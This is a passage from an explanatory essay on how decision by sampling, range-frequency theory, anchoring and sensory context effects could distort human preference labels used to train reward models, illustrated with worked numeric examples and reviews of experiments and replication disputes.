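Stewart (2009), in *Decision by sampling*, explains the steps with a gain of £12. The person calls to mind a few other sums, some from the scene in front of them and some from long-term memory. Suppose these are £1, £5, £33, £45 and £82. The person compares £12 with each of them, notes only which is larger, and counts the wins. Because £12 beats two of the five sums, its value is 2/5. For a sample of $n$ items,

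$$v(x) = \frac{\text{number of sampled items that } x \text{ beats}}{n}$$

Only which amount is larger counts in each comparison, so comparing £12 with £33 lowers the value of £12 exactly as much as comparing it with £82. The process relies on abilities that people demonstrably have. They are good at telling which of two stimuli is larger, though bad at estimating the size of either, and they keep track of frequencies well.

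If the sums people remember reflect the sums they encounter, the theory also explains why an extra £100 matters less to people as the sums grow. Stewart and his co-authors used about 320,000 payments into British bank accounts as a rough stand-in for the gains people remember. Small payments were far more common than large ones, so a rise from £100 to £200 moves a sum past many more payments in the ranking than a rise from £900 to £1,000. The resulting curve of value against money was close to a power function with an exponent of 0.47, within the range of 0.43 to 0.54 found in earlier experiments.

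Above about £10,000 the curve went flat, as if all large sums were equally attractive. Stewart attributes this to the assumption that people sample from memory at random. Someone thinking about the price of a house is more likely to recall other large sums than the price of a coffee. By the same reasoning, a labeller judging a medical answer would tend to recall other medical answers, so each kind of prompt would have its own context set even if the labeller never chose to use separate standards.

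### Two equal gaps with unequal values

Suppose a labeller remembers six answers, with hidden qualities of 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 9, and then reads new ones.

| Hidden quality of the new answer | Remembered answers it beats | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 5/6 |
| 8.9 | 5 | 5/6 |
| 9.1 | 6 | 1 |

The answers of quality 3 and 6 differ by 5/6 in value. The answers of quality 6 and 8.9 are almost as far apart in quality but have the same value, because the labeller remembers no examples between them. An improvement of only 0.2, from 8.9 to 9.1, adds 1/6 to the value.

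Range-frequency theory would give the two members of the second pair different values. If it weights range and frequency equally, takes the range as 3 to 9, and uses these ranks as the frequency values, the step from 3 to 6 is worth 2.7 points on a five-point scale and the step from 6 to 8.9 is worth about 1 point.

The tie also disappears if both answers are on the screen, because each is then part of the other's sample. The answer of quality 8.9 ranks above six of seven items and the answer of quality 6 ranks above five, so the better answer leads by only 1/7. An answer of quality 6 shown next to one of quality 3 leads by 6/7.

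These figures assume that the labeller notices every difference, but a labeller may well fail to notice that an answer of quality 6 is better than one of quality 5.5. In *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, Noguchi and Stewart (2018) count a win only if the difference is large enough.

A small sample also adds noise. If a labeller recalls six answers at random and the new answer is better than half of all the answers in memory, its value has a standard deviation of 0.20, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The same labeller could easily rate the same answer a point higher on another day.

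In 2008, Stewart and a colleague, Simpson, extended the theory to choices between options. The person keeps a tally of wins for each option and chooses one when its tally is ahead by a threshold $T$. If the options differ only in quality, the rule becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + (v_B/v_A)^T} = \sigma\big(T\ln v_A - T\ln v_B\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score of $T \ln v$. A reward model could therefore fit such choices perfectly and still learn the logarithm of a rank instead of the hidden quality. Raising the value from 1/6 to 2/6 would add as much to the score as raising it from 3/6 to 1, because both double the value. So a good fit to the choices is not evidence that the scores measure quality in equal units.

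### Recovering range effects from memory

The experiments on payments and salaries showed that range matters as well as rank, which is a problem for a theory that uses only rank. Brown and Matthews (2011), in *Decision by sampling and memory distinctiveness*, propose that some of these effects come from memory. Items close together are easy to confuse and therefore harder to recall, so they enter the sample less often.

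Their example is a wage of 20 among wages of 5, 10, 15, 20, 23, 24 and 25. It is higher than three of the other six, so its rank value is 0.5. If the three closely spaced wages above it each have only a 50% chance of coming to mind, the person compares it on average with three lower wages and 1.5 higher ones, and its value rises to 3/4.5, or 0.67. That is closer to its range value of 0.75, although the person has judged only which wages are higher, not by how much.

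In the full model, the similarity between two items falls exponentially with the distance between them, and an item is harder to recall the more similar it is to all the others. Brown and Matthews fitted range-frequency theory to the model's output. The best-fitting weight $w$ on the range value was 0 when memory was perfect and 0.95 when crowded items were hard to recall, so judgments based only on ranks looked as if they depended almost entirely on range. The model fitted real ratings of wages about as well as range-frequency theory did, but it had more adjustable parameters.

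The two theories still differ where the sample has a gap. If the labeller has a 50% chance of recalling each of the five crowded answers and always recalls the answer of quality 9, an answer of quality 6 has a value of 2.5/3.5, or 0.71, instead of 0.83. An answer of quality 8.9 has the same value, because weighting the remembered items can't give different values to two answers if no remembered item lies between them.

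Moving an extreme item further out should also change little, because an isolated item is already easy to recall. The theory therefore probably still has difficulty explaining the experiment in which Birnbaum and Rouvere moved the lowest and highest salaries.

### Rank as an efficient code

Ranks discard much information, but they may still be a sensible way to represent value. According to efficient coding theory, a nervous system with limited capacity should represent common values more finely than rare ones. Ranks do this because, as value increases, rank changes fastest where items are most common.

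Heng, Woodford and Polania (2020), in *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions*, work out what the best code would be. In their model, $n$ units each give a high or low signal about an item, and the brain keeps only the number of high signals. If $F$ is the share of items in the environment that are smaller, decision by sampling corresponds to a probability of $F$ that each unit signals high. For large $n$, the code that preserves the most information has a probability of

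$$\theta = \sin^2\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}F\right)$$

An item larger than 10% of the others then has a 2.4% chance of a high signal from each unit, instead of 10%. Probabilities near 0 or 1 make the count less variable. Decision by sampling preserved the least information of the three codes the researchers compared, but it picked the larger of two items with close to the best possible accuracy. It also requires little knowledge of the environment, because one remembered item is enough for each comparison.

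In the experiment, people judged which of two displays contained more items. They adapted to the range of numbers they had been seeing, as predicted for people who limit how much they learn about their surroundings. In the published reviews of *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions*, the reviewers write that decision by sampling best explains this behaviour. They also point out that the proposed codes may not be optimal when $n$ is small, which is the central problem in Rahul Bhui and Samuel Gershman's 2018 analysis of the theory.

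If this account is right, labellers would be best at telling apart answers of the quality they are used to. Someone who has mostly read weak answers would notice small differences between weak answers but be worse at noticing them between strong ones.

### The experiments and the dispute over them

The best-known test of the theory is Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*. In the first experiment, 41 students made 150 choices between gambles, for example between a 60% chance of £200 and a guaranteed £10. One group saw mostly small prizes (£10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500), and the other saw mostly large ones (£10, £310, £410, £460, £490 and £500). The researchers then estimated the value of each prize from the choices, assuming that people multiply value by probability.

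The first group chose as if £200 was worth more to them than £310 was to the second group. This matches the prizes' ranks, since £200 was larger than four of the other five prizes in its set and £310 was larger than only one. The estimated curves also shifted when the researchers varied the probabilities or delays. These shifts were about as large as the differences between individuals.

Alempaki, Canic and colleagues (2019), in *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes*, ran 14 new experiments. Stewart was on the team, along with economists who had less invested in the theory. The effect appeared in seven of eight close replications. Four further experiments mixed both sets of gambles in a single session, without marking which set each gamble came from. Everyone had the same context, so the theory predicts no difference between the sets. When the researchers analysed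 the two sets separately, they still found an effect of 0.13 on a scale where the top prize is worth 1, compared with 0.19 in the experiments with separate groups.

They also compared identical choices directly, without estimating any values. For example, both groups in one design chose between an 80% chance of £100 and a 20% chance of £500. The theory predicts that people who have seen mostly small prizes will choose the safer gamble more often, because £100 ranks higher for them. Across 20 such choices, their odds of choosing the safer gamble were about 10% lower than the other group's, a small difference but the opposite of what the theory predicts.

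Alempaki and colleagues used simulations to show how the original effect could arise without any change in people's values. They created 200 artificial choosers with fixed values and random errors. The analysis recovered the values correctly when the errors were equally large for every choice, but when the errors grew with the difference between the prizes, it produced the same false shift as in the students' data.

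A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that every comparison is equally noisy. If reward models trained on two labelling sessions give different scores, the cause may be a difference in noise or in the choice of items rather than a change in the labellers' values. Comparing the raw labels on items common to both sessions avoids this problem.

A related dispute concerns loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. In 2015, Lukasz Walasek and Stewart reported that loss aversion could disappear or reverse when they changed the ranges of gains and losses. André and de Langhe (2021), in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal*, objected that the estimates for each condition came from different gambles. When they used only the gambles common to all conditions, the differences in estimated loss aversion disappeared.

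Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains and losses experienced*, conceded the point about the estimates but found large differences in how often people accepted the common gambles. If gains in a session go up to £40 and losses only to £20, a £10 gain beats a quarter of the gains while a £10 loss is worse than half of the losses, so people should tend to reject an even chance of winning or losing £10. If the ranges are swapped, they should tend to accept it. The acceptance rates followed this pattern.

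André and De Langhe (2021) rejected this defence, arguing that researchers should look for data that only the theory in question predicts. The acceptance rates don't meet that standard. Doubling the range of evenly spread gains halves the rank of £10, but it also halves its range value, so range-frequency theory predicts the same pattern. The rates are good evidence that context changes people's decisions, but they can't show that it does so through rank alone.

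Some other evidence does not depend on fitted curves either. Stewart and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a small chance of £1.50 and a larger chance of 50p. Those who had mostly bought items priced between the two amounts tended to choose the £1.50 lottery, as if the difference between the prizes seemed larger to them. But the shoppers had chosen their own purchases, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In a 1992 experiment, people valued a gamble more highly when most of the sums they could choose from were large. The experimenter controlled the distribution of sums in this case, and rank is a natural explanation for the result.

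Context effects therefore hold up despite the dispute, but the claim that rank alone determines value has much weaker support. Decision by sampling makes two predictions about preference labels. The first is that a given difference between two answers has a larger effect on their values where remembered examples are close together. This is the safer prediction because range-frequency theory also implies it. The second is that two answers get the same value if no remembered example falls between them.

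### Strength ratings, expertise and drift

In some labelling tasks, people rate how much better one answer is than another. According to decision by sampling, the strength of the preference depends on the share of remembered answers that lie between the two. Suppose two recipes are as far apart in quality as two medical answers. If 40% of the recipes a labeller remembers fall between the two recipes, but only 5% of the remembered medical answers fall between the two medical answers, the preference between the recipes will seem eight times as strong. Under range-frequency theory, with equal weights on range and rank and a quality gap of a tenth of the range in both cases, it would still seem more than three times as strong. Difference comparability fails under both theories, and a developer who trained on these ratings would pass the distortion on to the model.

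Experience should have a similar effect on ratings. Suppose an expert remembers answers of quality 6, 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9, while a novice remembers answers of quality 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Both rate two new answers, of quality 6.5 and 8.2, on a five-point scale. The expert's ratings are 1.7 and 3.7, and the novice's are 4.3 and 5. They agree on the order, but the expert's ratings are lower and three times as far apart.

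A single labeller's scale also drifts as models improve. Suppose value depends on rank alone, an old model's answers are spread evenly between qualities 2 and 8, and a new model's between 5 and 11. A labeller who has read only the old model's answers gives them an average rating of 3. The table shows how ratings change as the labeller's memory comes to include the new model's answers.

| Answers the labeller remembers | Rating of an answer of quality 7 | Average rating of the new model's answers |
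|---|---|---|
| Only the old model's | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Equal numbers from both models | 3.3 | 3.75 |
| Only the new model's | 2.3 | 3.0 |

At first the ratings clearly show the improvement, but half of the new answers beat everything the labeller remembers and all get a 5, so their ratings don't show which are better. Later, the labeller can tell the new answers apart, but an answer of quality 7 is rated two points lower than before, and the average is back at 3, as if the model had never improved.

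The drift might be quick. Stewart and colleagues cite an effect of context after as few as ten trials. In their own experiments, the effect was as large in the first half of a session as in the second, though this result comes from the disputed estimates. They also expected people's earlier experience to mix with the values in the experiment, which would slow the change. A new labeller might drift within an afternoon, while one who remembers thousands of answers might drift over months.

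Ratings collected at different times may then not share a scale, even for a single prompt. If the medical ratings come from before the new model's release and the recipe ratings from several months after it, a recipe will tend to have a lower rating than an equally good medical answer.

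## Anchoring: how earlier numbers and items set the level of later judgments

In range-frequency theory and decision by sampling, a judgment depends on a whole set of earlier items. A single earlier number or item, called an *anchor*, can also shift a judgment. Psychologists use the word "anchoring" for at least three such effects, which have different consequences for preference labels.

In numeric anchoring, people consider a number and then make an estimate. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the result. People who had seen a higher number then gave higher estimates, even though they could see that the number was random. In a labelling task, the anchoring number might be a sample rating in the guidelines or the starting position of a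 slider.

An initial valuation can also set the level of later ones. Someone who has put a price on one bottle of wine will price the next bottle consistently with it, even if the first price was arbitrary. A labeller's first few ratings could influence the rest of a session in the same way.

The previous item can also affect a judgment. *Assimilation* pulls the judgment towards the previous item, and *contrast* pushes it away. A recipe rated just after a poor one would get a lower rating under assimilation and a higher one under contrast.

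### Arbitrary prices in an orderly pattern

The best-known evidence on initial valuations comes from six experiments in *Coherent Arbitrariness* by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003). In one, 55 business students saw six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories, and said whether they would buy each for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. Students with numbers above the median offered 57% to 107% more than those below it, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

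The other experiments used an unpleasant noise, because it has no market price and people can sample it before they value it. In one, 132 people heard a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds. The experimenters then asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for listening to sounds of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. This gap had not narrowed after nine rounds.

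In a version with longer sounds and higher payments, one group of students priced the sounds from shortest to longest, and the other from longest to shortest.

| Length of sound | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups asked for more money for longer sounds, and the price difference between the shortest and longest sounds was similar, at $3.37 and $3.15. But the first group wanted more for five minutes of noise than the second group wanted for ten, so pooling the prices would make the shorter sound seem worse. Preference labels could have the same problem. If recipes and medical answers were rated in different sessions, the ratings could order the answers correctly within each session but incorrectly across sessions.

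Anchors do not always preserve the gaps between judgments as well as they did here. In the experiment with 10-cent and 50-cent anchors, the ratios between prices were about the same in both groups, so the group with higher prices also had larger gaps in cents. When Ariely and colleagues had people bid against one another in small auctions, the bids for the shortest and longest sounds differed by 43 cents after a 10-cent anchor and by $1.64 after a one-dollar anchor. An anchor can therefore change the unit as well as the level, which would undermine difference comparability. A five-point rating scale leaves less room for gaps to widen than a price does.

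In the auctions, the bids within each group of six to eight people moved closer together over the rounds, but towards a level that depended on the group's anchor. A team of labellers who discuss their ratings might likewise agree closely on a level that another team would find far too generous. High agreement within a team is therefore weak evidence that its ratings are on the same scale as anyone else's.

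Early anchors seem to matter most. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different unpleasant sounds, with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. By the third sound, when everyone had considered all three anchors, the students who started with 10 cents and had just considered 90 asked for 45 cents, while those who started with 90 and had just considered 10 asked for 63 cents. If labelling works the same way, a calibration example at the start of a session could influence the labeller more than anything they see later.

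### How large and how reliable the effects are

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn’t Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with 10-cent and 50-cent anchors on 116 students in Bologna. The high-anchor group asked for 29% more than the low-anchor group, compared with 50% more in the original. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations, compared with about 0.94 in the original, and was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.19 to 0.71). The researchers followed the earlier analysis in treating every price above 100 cents as 101 cents. Without this cap, the two groups' averages were almost identical.

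The study can't settle whether the effect exists, although it is known as a failed replication. Maniadis and colleagues do not consider their evidence conclusive, and they could not compare the two data sets directly because the original data are lost. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*) argue that the replication was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a sizable one. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, so they had little room to fall, and rounding to the nearest five cents would hide even a doubling from 3 cents to 6. The critics also point out that the anchor's effect relative to the effect of the sound's length was similar in both studies.

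Other tests of valuations have had mixed results. A large experiment that asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine for an openly random price found no effect on their later asking prices. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, by Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, contrasts the inconsistent results for preferences with the robust results for factual estimates. That difference matters here because rating an answer is more like stating a preference than estimating how many countries belong to an organisation.

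*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, estimates the average effect across all kinds of judgment at 0.825 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). The effect remains large after corrections for publication bias. If estimates follow a normal distribution, a random person shown a high anchor will give a higher estimate than a random person shown a low one about 72% of the time. An effect of this size would shift ratings with a standard deviation of one point by about 0.8 points.

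Applying that average to labelling would be a mistake. Almost all of the variation between the results reflects real differences between studies, and the effect was smaller or absent when the numbers were random, seen only incidentally, or on a different dimension from the judgment. Incentives also reduced it. Labellers seldom have to decide whether an answer deserves more or less than a given number. A sample rating for a similar answer, or a score already filled in by an automatic grader, comes fairly close to that situation. A word count displayed beside the answer probably has little effect.

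### Whether the anchor changes the scale or the impression

A labeller who gives a recipe a 4 instead of a 3 after seeing a high number may think the recipe is better, or may only be using the numbers differently. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued in 2012 that the second explanation is often right, even for scales as objective as metres or pounds. According to their *scale distortion* theory, someone who has just considered a height of 800 metres finds lower heights small by comparison, and so gives a larger number to the same mental picture of the Eiffel Tower.

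Bahník (2021) reviews the evidence for this theory in *Anchoring without scale distortion*. People's estimates of a camera's price moved by a similar amount whether they had compared the anchor with the price of a camera or of a GPS device, as if only the number mattered. Comparing an item with another object, without a number, did not shift the later estimate. The effect also depended on the category. Estimating a raccoon's weight influenced the next estimate for a giraffe, but estimating a tricycle's weight did not.

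The theory has a convenient consequence for training. Suppose a labeller in session $k$ turns an answer's hidden quality $s$ into a rating by the rule

$$J_k(s) = a_k + b_k s, \qquad b_k > 0$$

where the anchors in the session affect $a_k$ and $b_k$ but leave $s$ unchanged. Within a session, the better answer always gets the higher rating, and the gap between two answers is $b_k(s_1 - s_2)$, so $a_k$ cancels. If all the ratings for a prompt come from one session, $a_k$ acts as a prompt offset. Training on gaps within prompts would ignore it, whereas a reward model trained on the ratings themselves would learn it as quality. A choice involves no numbers, so it would depend only on $s$, whether the answers belonged to one prompt or two.

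Bahník's own experiment casts doubt on scale distortion as a general explanation. He had 512 people compare 13 objects with random numbers from a simulated slot machine, for instance by judging whether the Eiffel Tower was taller or shorter than a certain number of metres. They estimated the sizes only after all 13 comparisons. Twelve other questions about metres therefore came between each number and the matching estimate, and if that explanation were right, they should have distorted the scale again. Even so, estimates were about 234 metres higher after the highest anchor than after the lowest. People's estimate for the previous object had a much smaller and less certain effect.

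A rival theory, selective accessibility, fits this result more easily. It holds that comparing an item with a number brings to mind facts consistent with that number, which then remain easy to recall. A labeller who considers whether a medical answer deserves a 5 would think of its strengths, and could still have them in mind when choosing between that answer and a recipe. Under this theory, anchoring could therefore affect choices as well as ratings.

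Bahník acknowledges that scale distortion might still hold if people remember the original numbers when they make their estimates, or treat each object as having a separate scale. But he also cites *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (2016), which found that an anchor can sometimes influence a judgment on a different scale, and the theory does not allow for that. The oldest explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence of adjustment in one direction from the anchor. The mechanism of anchoring is still too uncertain to guarantee that choices are unaffected.

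The experiments with unpleasant noises offer some direct evidence on choices. After pricing the long sounds, the students ranked the noise among eleven annoyances, including missing a bus and buying spoiled milk. Neither the anchor nor the order of the sounds affected its rank, though both had changed its price. Later, the students who had heard three different sounds chose between the noise and having a finger squeezed in a vise. Of those who had started with the low anchor, 72% chose the noise, compared with 64% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 44 people a substantial effect could easily have gone undetected. The difference was also in the direction expected if the low anchor had made the noise seem less unpleasant.

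A final experiment gave the opposite result. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people whether they would rather drink a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar or listen to the noise. The question specified one minute of noise for half of them and three minutes for the other half. Everyone then chose repeatedly between drinks of various sizes and noises lasting from ten seconds to eight minutes. On average, people in the one-minute group preferred the noise to the drink up to 82 seconds, and those in the three-minute group up to 162 seconds.

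In this experiment, an arbitrary number changed people's choices between two unlike experiences, a noise and a drink. But the choices were listed in order of duration, so deciding where to switch from the noise to the drink was much like marking a point on a scale of seconds. A labeller choosing between a recipe and a medical answer has no such list. The experiment therefore shows that anchors can affect choices, but not that they would affect an isolated choice between two texts as much.

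### Judging texts one after another

People who build search engines have long had assessors judge how well documents answer a query, which is similar to rating answers to a prompt. *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* (Scholer, Kelly and colleagues, 2013) found that assessors tended to give later documents higher scores if the earlier ones had been poor. The earlier documents seem to set a threshold for what counts as relevant. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) tests language models for the same effect. If a rating session began with weak answers, its remaining labels would probably be too generous.

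Anchoring also affects people who are not paid assessors. *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation* (Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz, 2015) reports strong evidence of it both in relevance judgments and in logs of ordinary searches, so a chatbot user's thumbs up or down may also depend on earlier answers. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) reports anchoring in a large collection of crowd labels, along with effects of fatigue, time of day and task switching. It also reports a bias related to the left side of the display, so the layout of a choice between two answers may affect the result.

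Scholer and colleagues found a contrast effect, whereas numbers usually pull later estimates towards them. When a labeller has just given a poor answer a 2, the poor answer could make the next one look better while the 2 pulls the next rating down. A small overall effect of the previous item might therefore be the result of two larger effects that partly cancel, and changing the rating scale or the instructions could change how much they cancel.

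The direction also depends on how people classify the earlier item. Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless reminded people of politicians involved in scandals, and those people then trusted politicians in general less but other individual politicians more. The politicians in the scandals counted as members of the category when people judged politicians in general, and as a standard of comparison when they judged other individuals. By analogy, one bad answer could lower a user's rating of a chatbot as a whole and raise the rating of its next answer. Similarity also matters, because earlier items that differ only moderately from the current one tend to produce assimilation, while extreme ones tend to produce contrast.

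Ratings also depend on whether people see the items together or one after the other. In experiments on facial attractiveness by Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman, an unattractive face got a higher rating when shown next to an attractive one, while the attractive face's rating did not change. The unattractive face got a lower rating when the attractive one came first. If the same holds for answers, labellers who rate two answers on one screen will record a smaller gap than labellers who rate them one after the other. Pooling ratings from the two layouts would then combine scores on different scales.

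### Predictions for ratings and choices

The firmest prediction from anchoring research is that the level of ratings will differ between sessions and between labellers. Numeric anchors, initial valuations and runs of poor documents can all produce these differences, whether or not the scale distortion theory is correct. The size of the differences is much less certain. The strongest anchors in the laboratory are numbers that people must explicitly consider, and the studies closest to the usual labelling task are those of relevance judgments.

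Same-prompt choices are safer, because a shift that affects both answers equally cancels. Contrast from the previous item need not affect them equally, though. Suppose a labeller's impression of an answer is

$$p = s + c\,(s - s_{\text{prev}})$$

where $s_{\text{prev}}$ is the quality of the answer read just before, and $c$, the strength of the contrast, is 0.2. The labeller has just read an excellent answer of quality 9 to some other prompt, and now compares two recipes of quality 6 and 5.6. If the better recipe comes first, it suffers from the comparison with the excellent answer and makes an impression of 5.4. The worse recipe follows it and makes an impression of 5.52, so the labeller picks the wrong one. In the opposite order the better recipe wins easily, by 6.08 to 4.92.

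If half the labellers read the recipes in each order, their votes split evenly, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the recipes equal scores. Contrast between neighbouring items therefore tends to blur small differences between answers to the same prompt, and random order keeps it from favouring either answer.

Choices between answers to different prompts would be unaffected if anchors changed only how labellers use numbers, but contrast within a topic could bias them systematically. The experiments do not establish which happens. Suppose a labeller who has recently read medical answers of quality 9 must choose between a medical answer of quality 7 and a recipe of quality 6.8. If the earlier answers lower the labeller's impression of the new medical answer to 6.6 but do not affect the recipe, the labeller chooses the recipe. Swapping the two answers' positions on the screen would not help,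 because the bias comes from what the labeller read about each topic beforehand. Such contrast is plausible because people's judgments of drinks or birds show less contrast when they believe the items belong to different categories. But none of these experiments asked people to choose between answers to different prompts, so the prediction for choices is much less secure than the one for ratings.

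## Whether choosing directly between unlike items avoids these effects

If context distorts ratings, a developer could stop asking for ratings and have people choose between the recipe and the medical answer. The case for doing so is a short argument:

1. Context changes only how people use a rating scale. Their impression of each item stays the same.
2. A direct choice uses no rating scale.
3. Therefore, context does not distort a direct choice between answers to different prompts.

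The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The scale distortion theory of anchoring is consistent with the first premise, but the experiment on the similarity of colours is evidence against that premise. Psychologists who study the senses have tested the premise more directly, because they often ask people to compare unlike things.

### Dots with dots, and dots with circles

To rate an item, a judge forms an impression of it and then turns that impression into a number. Context could shift the rating at either step. In *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, Mellers and Birnbaum (1982) used comparisons to find out which step it affects.

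Students first rated the darkness of small squares filled with dots. Six patterns, with 12 to 90 dots, appeared in every set. The other five patterns were fairly light for some students and fairly dark for the rest. Students with the light set rated the patterns of 12 and 18 dots further apart than those of 60 and 90 dots, and students with the dark set did the opposite. Range-frequency theory predicts this, because ratings spread out where items are crowded.

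Another 80 students saw the same sets but judged the difference or ratio in darkness between two patterns at a time. If the ratings had reflected impressions, the students with the light set and those with the dark set should have disagreed about which differences were larger. They largely agreed, and the darkness values that Mellers and Birnbaum estimated from the comparisons were almost identical. This is reassuring for same-prompt comparisons, because context had apparently changed only how the students turned impressions into numbers, in line with the first premise.

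The result was different when 157 students compared dot patterns with circles. They judged how far the size of a circle exceeded the darkness of a pattern, on a scale from −90 to 90, where zero meant an equal match. Everyone saw the same six circles, but the set of dot patterns differed between four groups. A pattern of 27 dots now had a higher darkness value for students whose other patterns were mostly light than for those whose other patterns were mostly dark. A wider range of patterns also brought the values closer together. The two results correspond to two formulas for the judged difference $D$ in context $k$:

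$$D = J_k(s_a - s_b) \quad \text{(dots with dots)}, \qquad D = J_k(c_a - s_{b,k}) \quad \text{(circles with dots)}$$

Here $s$ is the darkness of a pattern, $c$ is the size of a circle, and $J_k$ converts an impression into a number. Asking for a choice instead of a number would remove $J_k$. But in the second formula the darkness value also depends on the context, and it would still do so if people made choices. The students gave numbers, not choices, but context changed the point at which the pattern's darkness matched the circle's size, which is where a choice would switch from the circle to the pattern.

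In Mellers and Birnbaum's explanation, people judge each item against others of its kind before comparing across kinds. No unit measures both size and darkness, so they judge how large a circle is for a circle and how dark a pattern is for a pattern. This also casts doubt on the second premise, because a judge who writes down no number still needs a common scale, and an item's position relative to others of its kind provides one.

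Suppose labellers choose between a recipe $a$ and a medical answer $b$ in this way, with a separate range-frequency judgment $J$ for each topic:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[J_{\text{recipe}}(a) - J_{\text{medical}}(b)]\big)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how decisive the choices are. Like ratings from separate context sets, these choices would not show whether the recipes or the medical answers were better overall. A reward model trained on them would still score a middling recipe as high as a middling medical answer, however far apart they really are. The reversal from the rating example, in which a recipe of quality 6 beats a medical answer of quality 7, would also occur with choices.

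On a simpler reading of the dot experiments, context may have changed the students' impressions in both. If a light set made every pattern seem darker by the same amount, the shift would cancel when students compared two patterns and would show up only when they compared a pattern with something outside the set, such as a circle. On either reading, only comparisons within one kind are safe from these effects.

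### The same loudness at two pitches

Recipes and medical answers do share an attribute, which is how well they serve their prompts. In this respect they are more like a low tone and a high tone, which both have a loudness, than like circles and dots.

In 1988, Lawrence Marks asked people to rate the loudness of 16 tones with numbers. Half the tones were low (500 hertz) and half were high (2,500 hertz). In one condition, the low tones ranged from 35 to 75 decibels and the high tones from 50 to 85. In the other, the low tones ranged from 55 to 90 decibels and the high tones from 30 to 65. A low tone of 65 decibels got the same number as a high tone of 70 decibels in the first condition, but the same number as a high tone of 53 decibels in the second. The matching high tone therefore differed by 17 decibels between conditions, and an increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud.

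Marks at first attributed this to the way people use numbers, which would have left the first premise intact. Schneider and Parker (1990), in *Does stimulus context affect loudness or only loudness judgments?*, tested that explanation by having listeners choose which of two pairs of tones had the larger difference in loudness, instead of giving numbers. Each listener made 990 choices per condition, and the researchers used these to work out the loudness of each tone. A low-pitched tone of 68 decibels matched a high-pitched tone of 82 decibels when the other low-pitched tones were quiet, but matched a high-pitched tone of about 70 decibels when the others were loud. When the researchers changed the set of high-pitched tones instead, the match moved by only 4.5 decibels. In both experiments, all eight listeners shifted in the same direction.

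Schneider and Parker's task is more complicated than choosing between two answers. Marks used the simplest version in 1992, when he played a low-pitched and a high-pitched tone and asked which was louder. When he raised the level of all the high-pitched tones by 10 decibels, a high-pitched tone had to be 5 to 10 decibels stronger for people to choose it as often as before. *The Contingency of Perceptual Processing* also reports shifts in an experiment that involved no numerical judgments.

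The table compares these shifts with the change in context that produced them, measured as the change in one pitch's average level relative to the other's. For the 1988 experiment, it uses the midpoints of the ranges.

| Experiment | Task | Change in context | Change in match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks, 1988 | Give each tone a number | about 38 dB | 17 dB |
| Schneider and Parker, low tones changed | Choose the larger difference | about 23 dB | 12 dB |
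| Schneider and Parker, high tones changed | Choose the larger difference | about 25 dB | 4.5 dB |
| Marks, 1992 | Choose the louder tone | 10 dB | 5 to 10 dB |

A simple model shows what such shifts would mean for labels. Suppose the impression of an answer is $s - \lambda m$, where $m$ is the average quality of the answers of its kind that the labeller has read. A choice between answers $a$ and $b$ of kinds $A$ and $B$ then depends on

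$$(s_a - s_b) - \lambda\,(m_A - m_B)$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, context has no effect. If it is 1, any difference in average quality between the kinds disappears from the choices. In the loudness experiments, the change in match was between about 0.2 and 1 times the change in context. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the medical answers in a session average 7 and the recipes 5, a medical answer of quality 7 makes an impression of 3.5 and a recipe of quality 6.5 makes one of 4, so the labeller picks the recipe. Because the values in the table vary widely, correcting labels with a fixed value of $\lambda$ is risky.

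### Whether hearing is a good guide to reading

The loudness experiments refute the first premise as a general claim about judgment. They are weaker evidence about judgments of texts, because the cause probably lies in the senses. Arieh and Marks (2006), in *Differential effects of stimulus context in sensory processing*, review similar shifts in hearing, vision, touch, taste and smell, and attribute them to something like adaptation, which makes a room look dark to someone who has just come in from the sun.

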